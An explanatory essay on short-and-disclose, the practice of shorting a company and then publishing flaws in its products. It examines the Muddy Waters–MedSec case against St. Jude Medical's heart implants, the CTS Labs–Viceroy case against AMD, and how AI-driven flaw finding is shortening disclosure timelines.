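# Short selling paired with the disclosure of security flaws, and the effect of AI that finds flaws cheaply

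## What is short-and-disclose, and how does it differ from reporting a flaw or trading on a hack?

Short-and-disclose means betting that a company's share price will fall and then publishing a security flaw in the company's products. If investors react badly to the news, the price drops and the bet makes money. In the best-known case, in 2016, the hedge fund Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude Medical, a maker of heart implants, and then published flaws that a small security firm, MedSec, reported finding in the implants. Few other cases are public.

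Short-and-disclose combines security research and short selling, two trades that normally have little to do with each other. Security researchers look for flaws in software and hardware, and they have developed customs about whom to tell and when. Short sellers look for companies that the market overvalues. The combination is worth re-examining because AI systems can now find flaws quickly. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, now finds several a week in places where it once found a few a year.

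### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, such as open an account without the password. Most programming mistakes are only a nuisance, like a button that does nothing. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, also uses the term for weaknesses in hardware and in how a system is set up.

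An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. A window latch that does not quite catch is a vulnerability, and a method for lifting it from outside is an exploit. Some real flaws are very hard to exploit, which is one reason honest experts can disagree about how much a flaw matters.

"Zero-day" has several competing meanings, which are listed in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and makers deal with each other. On one common reading, a flaw is a zero-day if it becomes public before the maker knows of it. On another, it is a zero-day if it becomes public before a fix exists, whether or not the maker knew of it. US government policy uses the word for flaws that neither the maker nor the public knows about. Here a zero-day is any vulnerability that the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed.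 This includes a flaw that a finder reports in January and publishes in April with no fix ready, because the maker's customers are still exposed even though the maker had three months' notice.

### How a short sale works

An investor borrows 1,000 shares of an invented company from a broker and immediately sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. She still owes the broker 1,000 shares. A month later the price has fallen to $45. She buys 1,000 shares for $45,000 and returns them, which traders call covering. She has made $5,000, less the cost of the loan. If the broker charges 6% a year on the $50,000, one month costs her $250, and she keeps $4,750.

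If the price rises to $60 instead, the 1,000 shares she owes cost $60,000, so she loses $10,000 plus the $250. At $100 she would lose $50,000, and the price could go higher still. The *Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, warns that a short seller's possible loss has no limit for this reason. She must also pay the lender any dividend that falls due before she returns the shares.

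A put option is another way to make the same bet. It gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share price falls. The buyer pays a fee, called the premium, and can lose no more than that, as the finance company SoFi explains in the Miami Herald's *SoFi breaks down the move that can wipe out your portfolio*. With either tool, even an investor who is right about the company profits only if the share price falls by more than the bet costs before the investor runs out of time or money.

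Most short selling is lawful, though US law bans short sales that manipulate a price. Some short sellers, usually called activists, take a position and then try to persuade the market by publishing their case against the company, which may concern its accounts, products or managers.

### What a finder ordinarily does with a flaw

Security researchers do not usually get paid this way. Many of them use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the maker about a flaw before the public learns of it. Under the CISA guide, the maker should answer within about two or three business days, check the report, prepare a fix and agree on a publication date with the finder. Until that date, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. The maker then publishes an advisory, ideally crediting the finder.

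An embargo protects customers only while nobody else knows about the flaw. CISA and its partners point out that attackers may also find it, and that each additional person told could leak it. A maker with no deadline may also be slow to fix the flaw, so finders set one, which has usually been 90 days. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) gives the default as 45 days for CERT/CC and 120 for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers.

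These periods are shrinking because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the maker has a fix, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Silvanovich. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the AI company Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). So publishing a flaw before a fix exists is not by itself unusual or a sign of hostility.

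In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything without a waiting period, often including a working demonstration, and may give the maker no warning. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out its defenders' argument that customers can then protect themselves, press the maker for a fix and buy more wisely, and that other researchers can check the finding. But attackers can read the published details too. Finders historically turned to full disclosure out of frustration with companies that ignored or hid their reports.

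A bug bounty is a payment from a product's maker to someone who reports a flaw in it. The sums vary widely. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, a record, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the number of recipients above 700, so the average was at most about $24,000, while the hardest attacks on the Chrome browser earned $250,000. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, describes a startup that earned $6,500 after getting into OpenAI employees' accounts and reaching an internal code repository.

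Most bounty programmes let the maker decide whether a flaw ever becomes public, and the maker can stop accepting reports. In October, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

A finder can also sell a flaw to someone other than the maker. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) describes a crowded market that includes anonymous black-market buyers, as well as brokers who buy flaws and build defences for paying subscribers, who can include large corporations and government agencies. Other buyers want to use the flaw, and its value to them depends on the maker not knowing about it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017),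 a study of one criminal market, found that exploit prices there were equal to or higher than those on legitimate markets. The law does not always prevent such sales. In the Netherlands, a finder may not abuse a flaw but need not report it, and no law bans selling the information to third parties, according to *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023).

### The three parts of short-and-disclose

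When the St. Jude case broke, Rosenzweig (2016), in *Monetizing Software Bugs*, described it as a new way to put a market price on a bug, alongside the older choices of announcing the flaw, telling the maker, selling it or claiming a bounty. Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley, law professors at Columbia, later wrote in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019) about people who discover genuine vulnerabilities, trade on them and then expose them. Short-and-disclose can therefore be defined by three steps: someone finds a genuine flaw, someone takes a position that gains if the share price falls, and the flaw is then made public.

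Short-and-disclose requires both a short position and publication of the flaw. Publishing without the position is ordinary disclosure, coordinated or full, and a trader who takes the position without publishing can only hope that the market learns of the flaw some other way. The short seller's gain comes from other investors, chiefly whoever bought the borrowed shares before the news and held them as the price fell. A bounty, by contrast, comes out of the maker's budget, and a black-market payment comes from someone who wants to use or resell the flaw.

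The word "genuine" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because outsiders often cannot judge a finding on the day it appears. The Next Web reported in 2016 that St. Jude called the claims against it false and that University of Michigan researchers found MedSec's evidence inconclusive, so readers that week could not reliably classify the case. A flaw can also be real while the publisher exaggerates what an attacker could do with it. The flaw itself still meets the definition, but the exaggeration needs to be judged separately.

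### Four things people confuse with it

Short and distort is the practice most similar to short-and-disclose. Someone takes a short position and publishes bad news, but the news is false or misleading. Mitts and Talley consider it almost certainly unlawful to spread false information about a security risk in order to move a share price. The two practices can look identical to outsiders until somebody checks the claims.

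Insider selling before a breach is announced involves an intruder who has already got in, whereas short-and-disclose involves a flaw that an intruder might use. Equifax, a US credit bureau, disclosed in September 2017 that intruders had taken the personal data of tens of millions of people. US authorities charged two employees, Ying and Bonthu, with insider trading before the announcement. *New Lessons About Data Breaches Insider Trading* notes that Bonthu had never traded Equifax options before, which prosecutors could offer as circumstantial evidence that he knew the news was important. Employees owe their company a duty of trust, and they trade on information it has not yet given its shareholders. Someone who finds a flaw by taking apart a product from outside has no such duty and has produced the information independently.

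The distinction also matters for reading the statistics. Mitts and Talley found unusual activity in put options in the weeks before companies announced breaches, but they acknowledge that trading by employees could produce the same pattern. Freshfields' *trading on a hack* adds that any deliberate breach involves at least one outsider with early knowledge, the hacker. Trading on early knowledge of a breach may be common, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone publishes a flaw for profit.

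Other criminals break in to steal news and trade on it, as with the hacked earnings announcements in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019). The stolen news usually has nothing to do with security, and the criminals publish nothing because the company will release the news itself.

An extortionist threatens to publish a flaw unless the maker pays, so he earns money by staying silent, whereas a short seller earns nothing until the flaw is public. A bounty differs from both because the maker offers the payment in advance and the finder accepts its terms. A short seller who offered to drop a report in return for payment would be engaging in extortion, regardless of his trading position and even if the flaw were real.

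### Two hard cases

Suppose a finder reports a flaw to the maker, waits out the full 90 days, and publishes on the agreed date while holding a short position. This is both coordinated disclosure and short-and-disclose, because it follows every step of the first and has all three parts of the second. The two can overlap because coordinated disclosure concerns who hears about the flaw and in what order, while short-and-disclose concerns who stands to gain when it becomes public. A case can also still count as short-and-disclose if someone other than the maker is warned privately first. Roberts (2016), in *The Ethics of Short Selling Cyber Victims*, noted that Muddy Waters told the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, about its claims before going public.

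Telling the maker first reduces the likely harm, since customers may have a fix by the time attackers read the news. But a finder who has shorted the stock still has mixed interests. If the maker asks for two more weeks, a finder with no position can consider only whether the delay would protect customers, while one with a position is also paying to borrow shares and hoping for a strong market reaction. The maker may also share something in confidence during the embargo, such as how many customers the flaw affects. A finder who trades on that is using the company's own secret and starts to resemble the Equifax employees.

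In the second case, the finder holds no position but takes payment from a fund that does. For example, MedSec supplied research to Muddy Waters, which held the short position, published the report and gave MedSec a share of its profit. Neither party did everything the definition requires, but the definition should apply to the arrangement as a whole, since otherwise any two people could escape it by dividing the work. A share of the profit also gives the finder much the same interest in a falling price as a short position would.

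A flat fee weakens that interest and makes the finder look more like someone selling to a broker, but the fund is still practising short-and-disclose and the finder is knowingly supplying the fund. The definition stops applying when the finder and the trader have no arrangement. If a researcher with no stake in the outcome publishes a flaw, and strangers short the shares after reading the report, that is ordinary disclosure followed by trading on public news.

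## What happened when Muddy Waters and MedSec bet against St. Jude Medical?

St. Jude Medical, based in St. Paul, Minnesota, made small computers that surgeons implant in a patient's chest to control the heartbeat. Its pacemakers send weak electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Its defibrillators detect dangerous rhythms and can deliver a strong shock to stop them. Its resynchronization devices treat some patients with heart failure. Together, these products brought in 46% of the company's revenue in 2015.

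The implants have radios so that doctors can adjust them without surgery, using a computer in the clinic called a programmer. Patients usually received a bedside monitor, the Merlin@home, which collected data from the implant and sent it to St. Jude's network. The monitor was never supposed to control the implant. Much of the later dispute was about whether an attacker could make a monitor behave like a programmer.

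Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who later helped check the claims, explains in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* why such a device is hard to secure. A doctor in an emergency room the patient has never visited may need immediate access to the implant, so passwords and elaborate procedures are impractical. Many makers instead require someone to hold a wand within inches of the patient's chest before the implant will obey commands sent from farther away. St. Jude's implants did not require this.

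### MedSec's study and the deal with Muddy Waters

MedSec was a small Florida company, launched in 2015, specialising in medical device security. Its chief executive, Justine Bone, said in MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* that it had spent more than 18 months researching the industry. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy*, MedSec examined products from four major makers and judged St. Jude's by far the weakest. MedSec bought used monitors, often online, and got the device programmers through a licensed physician.

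St. Jude had an e-mail address for researchers to report flaws, but MedSec did not use it. When the study was largely complete, MedSec went to Muddy Waters, run by Carson Block. Cardiovascular Business (2016), citing Bloomberg, reported that this happened about three months before publication. Bone's stated reason was that St. Jude had dismissed earlier warnings from other researchers, but not everyone in her field accepted that justification.

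Muddy Waters licensed MedSec's research, hired the company as a consultant and agreed to pay it compensation tied to the fund's investment profits. Gizmodo Australia described a fee that rose as St. Jude's share price fell. Some press reports, including one in Cardiovascular Business, say MedSec also held a short position. Muddy Waters' published summary mentions only the licence, the consulting and the share of profits.

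Muddy Waters also had the support of Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist at the University of Chicago. Nayak told his patients to unplug their home monitors and said he would implant no more St. Jude devices until the company fixed the problems. He was not independent, because he was MedSec's medical adviser and sat on its board, as Muddy Waters disclosed.

### The report of 25 August 2016

Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August without warning St. Jude. In the opening pages, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, Muddy Waters said it had watched MedSec demonstrate two attacks. The first, which it called a "crash" attack, made an implant malfunction, in some cases apparently pacing the heart at a dangerous rate. The second drained the implant's battery.

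Muddy Waters complained that St. Jude's system lacked basic protections such as encryption and reliable checks on who was sending a command. It wrote that low-skilled hackers could exploit the key flaws, that an attack could reach any St. Jude implant within roughly 50 feet, and that attacks could in theory happen on a very large scale. It pointed to the hundreds of thousands of home monitors in circulation, which anyone could buy second-hand for about $35.

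Muddy Waters based its investment case on a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would have to recall its heart devices and stop selling them for at least two years while it repaired the system, which would cut its revenue by nearly half. The two-year estimate came from conversations with industry experts. MedSec had not tested any resynchronization devices, but Muddy Waters said it assumed they shared the flaws because they worked with the same home monitors.

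In its report, Muddy Waters left out or blacked out technical information that it thought would help an attacker. It gave a version of the report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security, and wrote that it knew of no imminent threat to patients. But Joshua Corman, who founded I Am The Cavalry, a group that brings device makers and security researchers together, said in The Security Ledger's *The Big Short* that a skilled reader might learn enough from the 30-page report to reproduce the findings.

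### What the share price did

St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day, but some news stories gave the larger fall at the day's low. Healthcare Innovation's *Muddy Waters Report* (2016), citing CNBC, reported that the shares were briefly down more than 8%, and Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016) put the fall at as much as 10%. Some of the recovery came after St. Jude denied the claims that afternoon.

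A few hours after the report came out, St. Jude's shares were at $77.39, down 5.47%, which implies an earlier price of about $82. On Friday they fell another 3% before trading stopped in the afternoon so that St. Jude could issue a longer rebuttal. When trading resumed, they returned to about $78, where they had started the day, according to Newmarker (2016), in *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*. By Monday evening they were at $79.45, 3% below their price before the report.

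These figures are hard to interpret because Abbott Laboratories, a larger healthcare company, had agreed in April to buy St. Jude for about $25 billion, or $85 a share. The companies expected to complete the sale before the end of the year.

An agreed takeover ties the target's share price to the offer. Shareholders who expect to receive $85 in a few months will not sell for much less, whatever they think of the company's pacemakers. If the deal collapses, their shares are worth only what the company is worth on its own. The market price therefore sits between those two values, and its position depends mostly on how likely investors think the deal is to close.

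If St. Jude would have been worth $60 a share without Abbott, a price of $82 implies an 88% chance that the deal goes through, because 88% of the $85 deal price plus 12% of $60 is $82. A price of $78 implies a 72% chance. That drop in the odds would explain the whole first-day fall, even if investors still valued St. Jude alone at $60. If the odds had stayed at 88%, the stand-alone value would have had to fall to about $27 to produce the same drop in price. This calculation ignores the short wait for the money, and the $60 is a guess, but other plausible guesses give a similar pattern.

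Investors had some reason to worry about the deal, because Abbott was already reluctant to complete another purchase, of the diagnostics company Alere, which was suing to make it do so. I think much of the 5% fall reflected worry about the Abbott deal, and that Abbott's offer also kept the price from falling further. The fall is therefore a poor measure of what investors thought the flaws would cost St. Jude.

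At the first day's close, the short sale had gained about $4 a share before costs. But Abbott went through with the purchase in January 2017 at roughly the agreed value, and anyone who had sold short at $82 and held until Abbott paid lost money.

### Denial and lawsuit

On the first day, St. Jude's chief technology officer, Phil Ebeling, called the allegations "absolutely untrue". On Friday the company called the report "false and misleading", according to Fortune's *St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors* (2016). St. Jude said that MedSec had studied older monitors that had not received automatic updates, that the implants could communicate by radio only within about 7 feet, and that a screenshot Muddy Waters had offered as evidence of a crash showed a device working normally.

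Muddy Waters answered with a video of a crash test on a pacemaker. It also hired a former CIA behavioural analyst and polygrapher to study the wording of St. Jude's rebuttal. It published his finding that the rebuttal showed signs of deception throughout, in Hedge Fund Alpha's *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* (2016), but an analysis of wording gives no evidence about the pacemakers.

St. Jude then sued Muddy Waters, MedSec, Block, Bone and Nayak in federal court in Minnesota and announced the suit on 7 September. Star Tribune described it as a defamation case, and The Washington Times (2016) quoted the accusation of a "malicious scheme to manipulate" the market. Chief executive Michael Rousseau said the company wanted to deter others from frightening patients for profit and bypassing the established channels for security reports, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short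 Seller Muddy Waters* (2016).

Crotti (2016) reported in October that the defendants denied spreading false claims and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what they had published. They filed expert evidence with their answer because St. Jude's case depended on the claims being false.

### The first outside checks

Researchers at the University of Michigan examined the claims within days. Kevin Fu, who directed the university's centre for medical device security, said his team could produce the error messages Muddy Waters had shown even when there was no security problem. He compared the report to claiming that hackers have taken over a computer and then finding that the keyboard was unplugged.

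Fu said, "We're not saying the report is false," but called the evidence inconclusive. The review showed that the published screenshots did not prove a crash attack, but it left open whether St. Jude's devices were secure. Even so, Reuters then summarised the review as having undermined the allegations.

Robert Graham, a security researcher who writes the Errata Security blog, was much harsher. He wrote that the report was "full of misleading details and outright lies". He said Muddy Waters had written it to scare investors quickly, without expecting it to survive long scrutiny.

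The defendants' lawyers had hired Bishop Fox, a security consultancy. One of its partners, Carl Livitt, led a team of six that included a physician, a radio specialist and Green. They worked at MedSec's offices in Miami for four days in late September, and Livitt returned with a colleague in October. In *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt*, Livitt (2016) concluded that Muddy Waters and MedSec's statements about St. Jude's security were "by and large, accurate".

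The team confirmed the central allegation. With software that MedSec had written, a home monitor could send commands to an implant as if it were a programmer. It could turn off a defibrillator's treatment or deliver a shock, which was worse than either attack in the August summary. St. Jude had said in its lawsuit that home monitors could not change treatment settings, a claim Livitt called demonstrably false.

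Readers have good reason to discount the report, because the defendants paid for it, MedSec supplied every device, and the team followed MedSec's instructions and did no research of its own. Livitt presented this approach as a way of staying impartial. But the team repeated the main demonstration on a second monitor after checking that its seal was unbroken. Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that the repeat took less than three hours and only cheap tools. The team's own instruments recorded the shock, so it is hard to see how a biased client could have faked it. The design faults were also plain in St. Jude's software, which the team read.

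The FDA responded at the time by repeating its advice that patients should keep using the devices (Finkle 2016, *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked*).

### What the FDA found

The FDA opened an investigation in August 2016, soon after Muddy Waters published its report. On 9 January 2017, days after Abbott took over St. Jude, the FDA confirmed the flaws in the monitors and the implants (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack, and it judged that the devices' health benefits outweighed the security risk.

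On the same day, St. Jude released a fix for the home monitors, which downloaded it automatically over the following months. An FDA inspection record (2017) shows that the company had tried the new software on a small group from 7 December. *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), from the US agency CISA, credited MedSec with finding the flaw that this update addressed and noted that St. Jude had confirmed the flaw.

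The FDA inspected a St. Jude plant in California that February and sent Abbott a warning letter in April. The FDA wrote that the company had not followed its own procedures when it evaluated the report of 25 August 2016. The FDA also wrote that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security review in 2014 and then left the findings out of its risk assessments, which made several poorly controlled risks look acceptable, according to Walker's *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. DOTmed's *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues* reported that the review had already flagged a universal unlock code built into the company's defibrillators.

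The same letter covered a separate defect that made batteries fail early, which the FDA linked to two deaths. St. Jude later paid $27 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly sold defective heart devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million*. The battery defect was unrelated to hacking, and MedSec did not uncover it.

Fixing the implants took longer than fixing the monitors. On 29 August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware (the software built into the device) for 465,000 St. Jude pacemakers in the United States. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) includes the full notice. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. The updated pacemakers required authorization from any equipment that tried to communicate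 with them.

Defibrillators got their update in April 2018, nearly 20 months after the Muddy Waters report. Doctors could switch off the radio in devices that could not accept the update, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*.

### How the lawsuit ended

Abbott took over the suit when it bought St. Jude and continued it after the FDA confirmed flaws. When St. Jude announced the suit, it argued in a statement, which DOTmed later quoted, that the case mattered to patients, doctors, responsible researchers, and shareholders who had lost money because of false accusations.

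In May 2017 Muddy Waters posted on Twitter a photograph of one paragraph from a settlement proposal. The paragraph would have barred the firm from telling the FDA and Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices unless it received a subpoena, and even then it would have had to notify Abbott and wait 14 days. Abbott confirmed that the paragraph was genuine but said Muddy Waters had cut the next sentence, which disclaimed any wish to interfere with a government inquiry. Abbott said it only wanted the firm to follow normal disclosure practice in future, according to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017).

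The suit was still running in September 2017, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). The parties "quietly settled" in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. Because they settled, no court decided whether the August report was false, or whether a short seller who publishes a genuine flaw breaks the law.

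### Were the flaws real?

The flaws were real, and the best evidence comes from people who had no reason to help MedSec. St. Jude itself validated the monitor flaw, and its outside reviewer had found the unlock code more than two years before the Muddy Waters report. The FDA, which had access to the company's files, listed rapid battery depletion and inappropriate pacing as harms an attacker could cause. These broadly match the two attacks Muddy Waters described.

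One guess also held up. MedSec had not tested resynchronization devices, but the 2017 and 2018 updates covered them too.

Fu was still right about the screenshots. Muddy Waters published weak evidence for a claim that was largely true. This happens easily when a publisher withholds its strong evidence for safety reasons. As a result, outsiders in August 2016 had no good way to tell a real finding from a bluff.

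### Did the report overstate them?

Muddy Waters said the attacks could work from roughly 50 feet away. Livitt's team measured a range of 10 feet under controlled conditions, closer to St. Jude's figure of 7. The team calculated that extra equipment could extend the range to around 45 feet or more, but nobody had demonstrated this.

Muddy Waters also wrote that low-level hackers could exploit the key flaws. CISA said in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that an attacker would need high skill and would have to be near the patient. Green's three hours are consistent with this, since his team had MedSec's software and guidance, and MedSec had needed many months to get that far.

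Livitt saw implants stop responding by radio, and one pacemaker recovered after about ten days, but he did not have enough evidence to say whether the crash attack could disable a device permanently. The large-scale attack was a hypothesis. Livitt thought it plausible from his experience of breaking into other companies' networks, but he had not examined St. Jude's. The worry had some basis, because the flaw that St. Jude fixed in January 2017 allowed a remote attacker to interfere with traffic between a monitor and the company's website, though this was far from a demonstrated mass attack.

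The business forecast was the furthest off, as nothing like a two-year halt in sales followed. A recall did come, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, called it the first FDA recall over cybersecurity risk. But the FDA used "recall" to mean a corrective software update. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers, and Abbott was building new ones with the update already loaded. I think the business forecast was the overstatement that matters most, because lost revenue bears directly on the share price, and Muddy Waters stood to gain if the price fell.

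St. Jude also overstated its case when it called the allegations "absolutely untrue." The denial was wrong, and the company already had a 2014 review that contradicted it.

### Were patients worse or better off?

Nobody has reported an attacker harming a patient through these flaws, the outcome critics feared most. In August 2017, the FDA knew of no such cases, and CISA noted that working exploit code was not public.

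Patients carried some extra risk. For 137 days, from 25 August 2016 until the first fix on 9 January 2017, anyone could know that St. Jude's monitors could be used to get into the implants. Pacemaker patients waited a year for their update. Some patients must also have been frightened, though I know of no measurement of that. Nayak's advice to unplug the monitor also had a drawback, because a disconnected monitor sent doctors no data and could not download the January fix. The FDA told patients to keep their monitors connected.

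The update carried a small risk. In St. Jude's earlier experience, 0.003% of firmware updates left a device completely dead. At that rate, about 14 devices would have failed if all 465,000 pacemakers had received this update. Many patients did not take it, at least at first. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

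However, patients did end up with safer implants. Whether the short sale helped bring that about depends on what St. Jude would have done without it. The 2014 review is evidence that the short sale helped. A reviewer paid by St. Jude had told the company about a serious weakness, but St. Jude rated the risk acceptable and still had not fixed the weakness when MedSec bought its monitors. I would guess that St. Jude would have acted more slowly if MedSec had only sent it a private e-mail.

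MedSec could also have taken the findings to the FDA and Homeland Security without a hedge fund and set St. Jude a deadline for publication. The FDA had the power to inspect and to send warning letters, and most of the documented pressure after August 2016 came from the FDA. That route might have produced the same fixes without the months of public exposure. Since nobody tried it, I can only conclude, fairly weakly, that patients were probably better off than if MedSec had kept silent, and possibly worse off than if it had gone to the regulator first.

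## What happened in the AMD case, and how many others are known?

About a year and a half after Muddy Waters published its report on St. Jude, something similar happened to Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which makes processors for personal computers and servers. On 13 March 2018, CTS Labs, a six-person security firm in Tel Aviv, announced that it had found 13 flaws in AMD's newest products. It had told AMD the day before. Within hours, the short seller Viceroy Research published a 25-page report arguing that the flaws would bankrupt AMD.

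CTS had opened in January 2017 and had never published a flaw before. Someone registered amdflaws.com at least three weeks before the AMD disclosure, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism*, and the site offered video interviews and images for journalists to use. CTS also briefed a few reporters before it told AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. In a disclaimer, CTS wrote that it "may have, either directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the shares of companies whose products it studied.

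Viceroy's report, which it called an "obituary", valued AMD's shares at $0.00 and said the company would have no choice but to file for bankruptcy. The report came out a little over 30 minutes after the CTS announcement according to Motherboard, or three hours after it according to *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018). Even three hours is very little time to write 25 pages about a chipmaker's finances, so Viceroy must have had the research in advance.

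### Who had the research early

Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, told Motherboard that an anonymous tipster had sent him the CTS report the week before publication, and that he and his colleagues had shorted AMD after deciding the flaws endangered its finances. The dates he gave varied. Reuters reported that he received the report at about 4 p.m. on Monday, the day before publication. In SearchSecurity's *Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions*, he said it had probably arrived earlier and that he was still checking.

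CTS denied any link to Viceroy. Its finance chief, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, said Viceroy was not a client and CTS had sent it nothing. He believed Viceroy had received the report from a third party that CTS had shared it with.

CTS gave conflicting answers about who that could have been. A spokesperson told SearchSecurity that the report had gone to AMD and other companies on Monday, to Dan Guido before that, and to no one else. Guido, who headed the New York security firm that CTS had hired to check its findings, denied leaking the report and said he had no position in AMD. But according to Insurance Journal (2018), CTS executives told Reuters that they had shared findings with clients who pay for research on hardware flaws. They would not say who the clients were or when they got the information.

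A week later, Luk-Zilberman gave more detail in an interview with Kahan (2018), *Company Behind AMD Vulnerabilities Report Denies Ties to Short Selling Outfit*. He said that CTS had begun the research on its own and then looked for customers to finance it, and that those customers knew from the start that it concerned AMD. Before publication, CTS sold them a general description of the problems without the technical detail. He said, "We're coming from a position, but that doesn't mean we're wrong," which could refer to a financial position or only to a point of view.

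These statements are consistent if the spokesperson meant the full technical report and the clients received only a summary. A summary would have been enough for a trader, who needs to know that a flaw exists and roughly how bad it will sound. When Cutress and a colleague asked whether the original client was inside or outside the chip industry, the CTS executives ended the call. Cutress also found a 2018 SEC listing of Luk-Zilberman as president of a New York hedge fund, NineWells Capital. The listing helps explain why so many people suspected a trade in AMD shares, but it is not evidence of one.

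Reuters reported a jump in short selling of AMD shares on the Friday and Monday before the announcement. AMD told the authorities about unusual trading in its stock, according to BusinessWorld's *AMD confirms chip security flaw, says report exaggerated danger*. AMD learned of the flaws only on Monday, so if the Friday trades were based on knowledge of the flaws, that knowledge must have come from CTS or someone who got the research from it.

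The AMD case is therefore only a suspected example of short-and-disclose, because nobody has proved an arrangement between the finder, CTS, and the trader, Viceroy. The case qualifies if CTS or one of its clients stood to gain from a falling price, but if both companies' denials are true and complete, Viceroy simply traded on a leaked copy of someone else's research. The public accounts do not settle which happened.

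### How bad the flaws were

Most of the flaws affected the Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside AMD's chips that protects secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, even from someone who controls the rest of the computer. CTS reported ways for an attacker to run their own code on it. CTS also reported "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the chipset, which passes data between the main processor and the rest of the machine. ASMedia, a Taiwanese company, had supplied the chipset's design.

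Guido's firm tested the attacks, and Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that CTS's code worked as described on the hardware the firm tried. CTS paid for this work, about $16,000 according to Reuters. Check Point, an Israeli security company, took no payment. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) confirmed the two flaws the company could test and called the way CTS had published its research "very irresponsible".

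All the attacks required the attacker to already have administrator rights on the computer. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, mocked the announcement for this reason. Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited* reports that he compared it to warning people that replacing a computer's basic software with an evil version might cause a security problem. AMD also pointed out that an administrator can already read, change or delete any file.

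CTS gave a reasonable answer in *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, asking why AMD had built a Secure Processor at all if administrators were supposed to have access to everything. One of the processor's features is meant to stop a dishonest administrator at a cloud company from reading customers' data.

The flaws would have made a break-in worse, though they would not have helped anyone break into a computer. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system normally removes an infection. Trail of Bits said the flaws could let malware survive a reinstallation, and could let intruders defeat a Windows feature that protects the passwords they use to reach other machines. That matters to a large company or a cloud provider and much less to someone with one PC at home.

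INCIBE's *CVE-2018-8930* (2018) records an official severity score of 9.0 out of 10, or "critical", for the group of flaws that CTS named Masterkey. The score does not measure how likely an attack is. Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk for most users and thought that most attackers could not have built usable attack tools even if CTS had published every detail.

### What AMD fixed, and whether a day's notice made sense

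On 20 March, eight days after hearing from CTS, AMD acknowledged the flaws. In a statement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Initial AMD Technical Assessment of CTS Labs Research* (2018), AMD said they were in the Secure Processor's firmware and in the chipset, not in the design of its main processors. According to eWEEK, AMD promised updates "in the coming weeks" and expected them not to slow computers down. CTS replied that many fixes would take months and that the chipset flaws might require new hardware.

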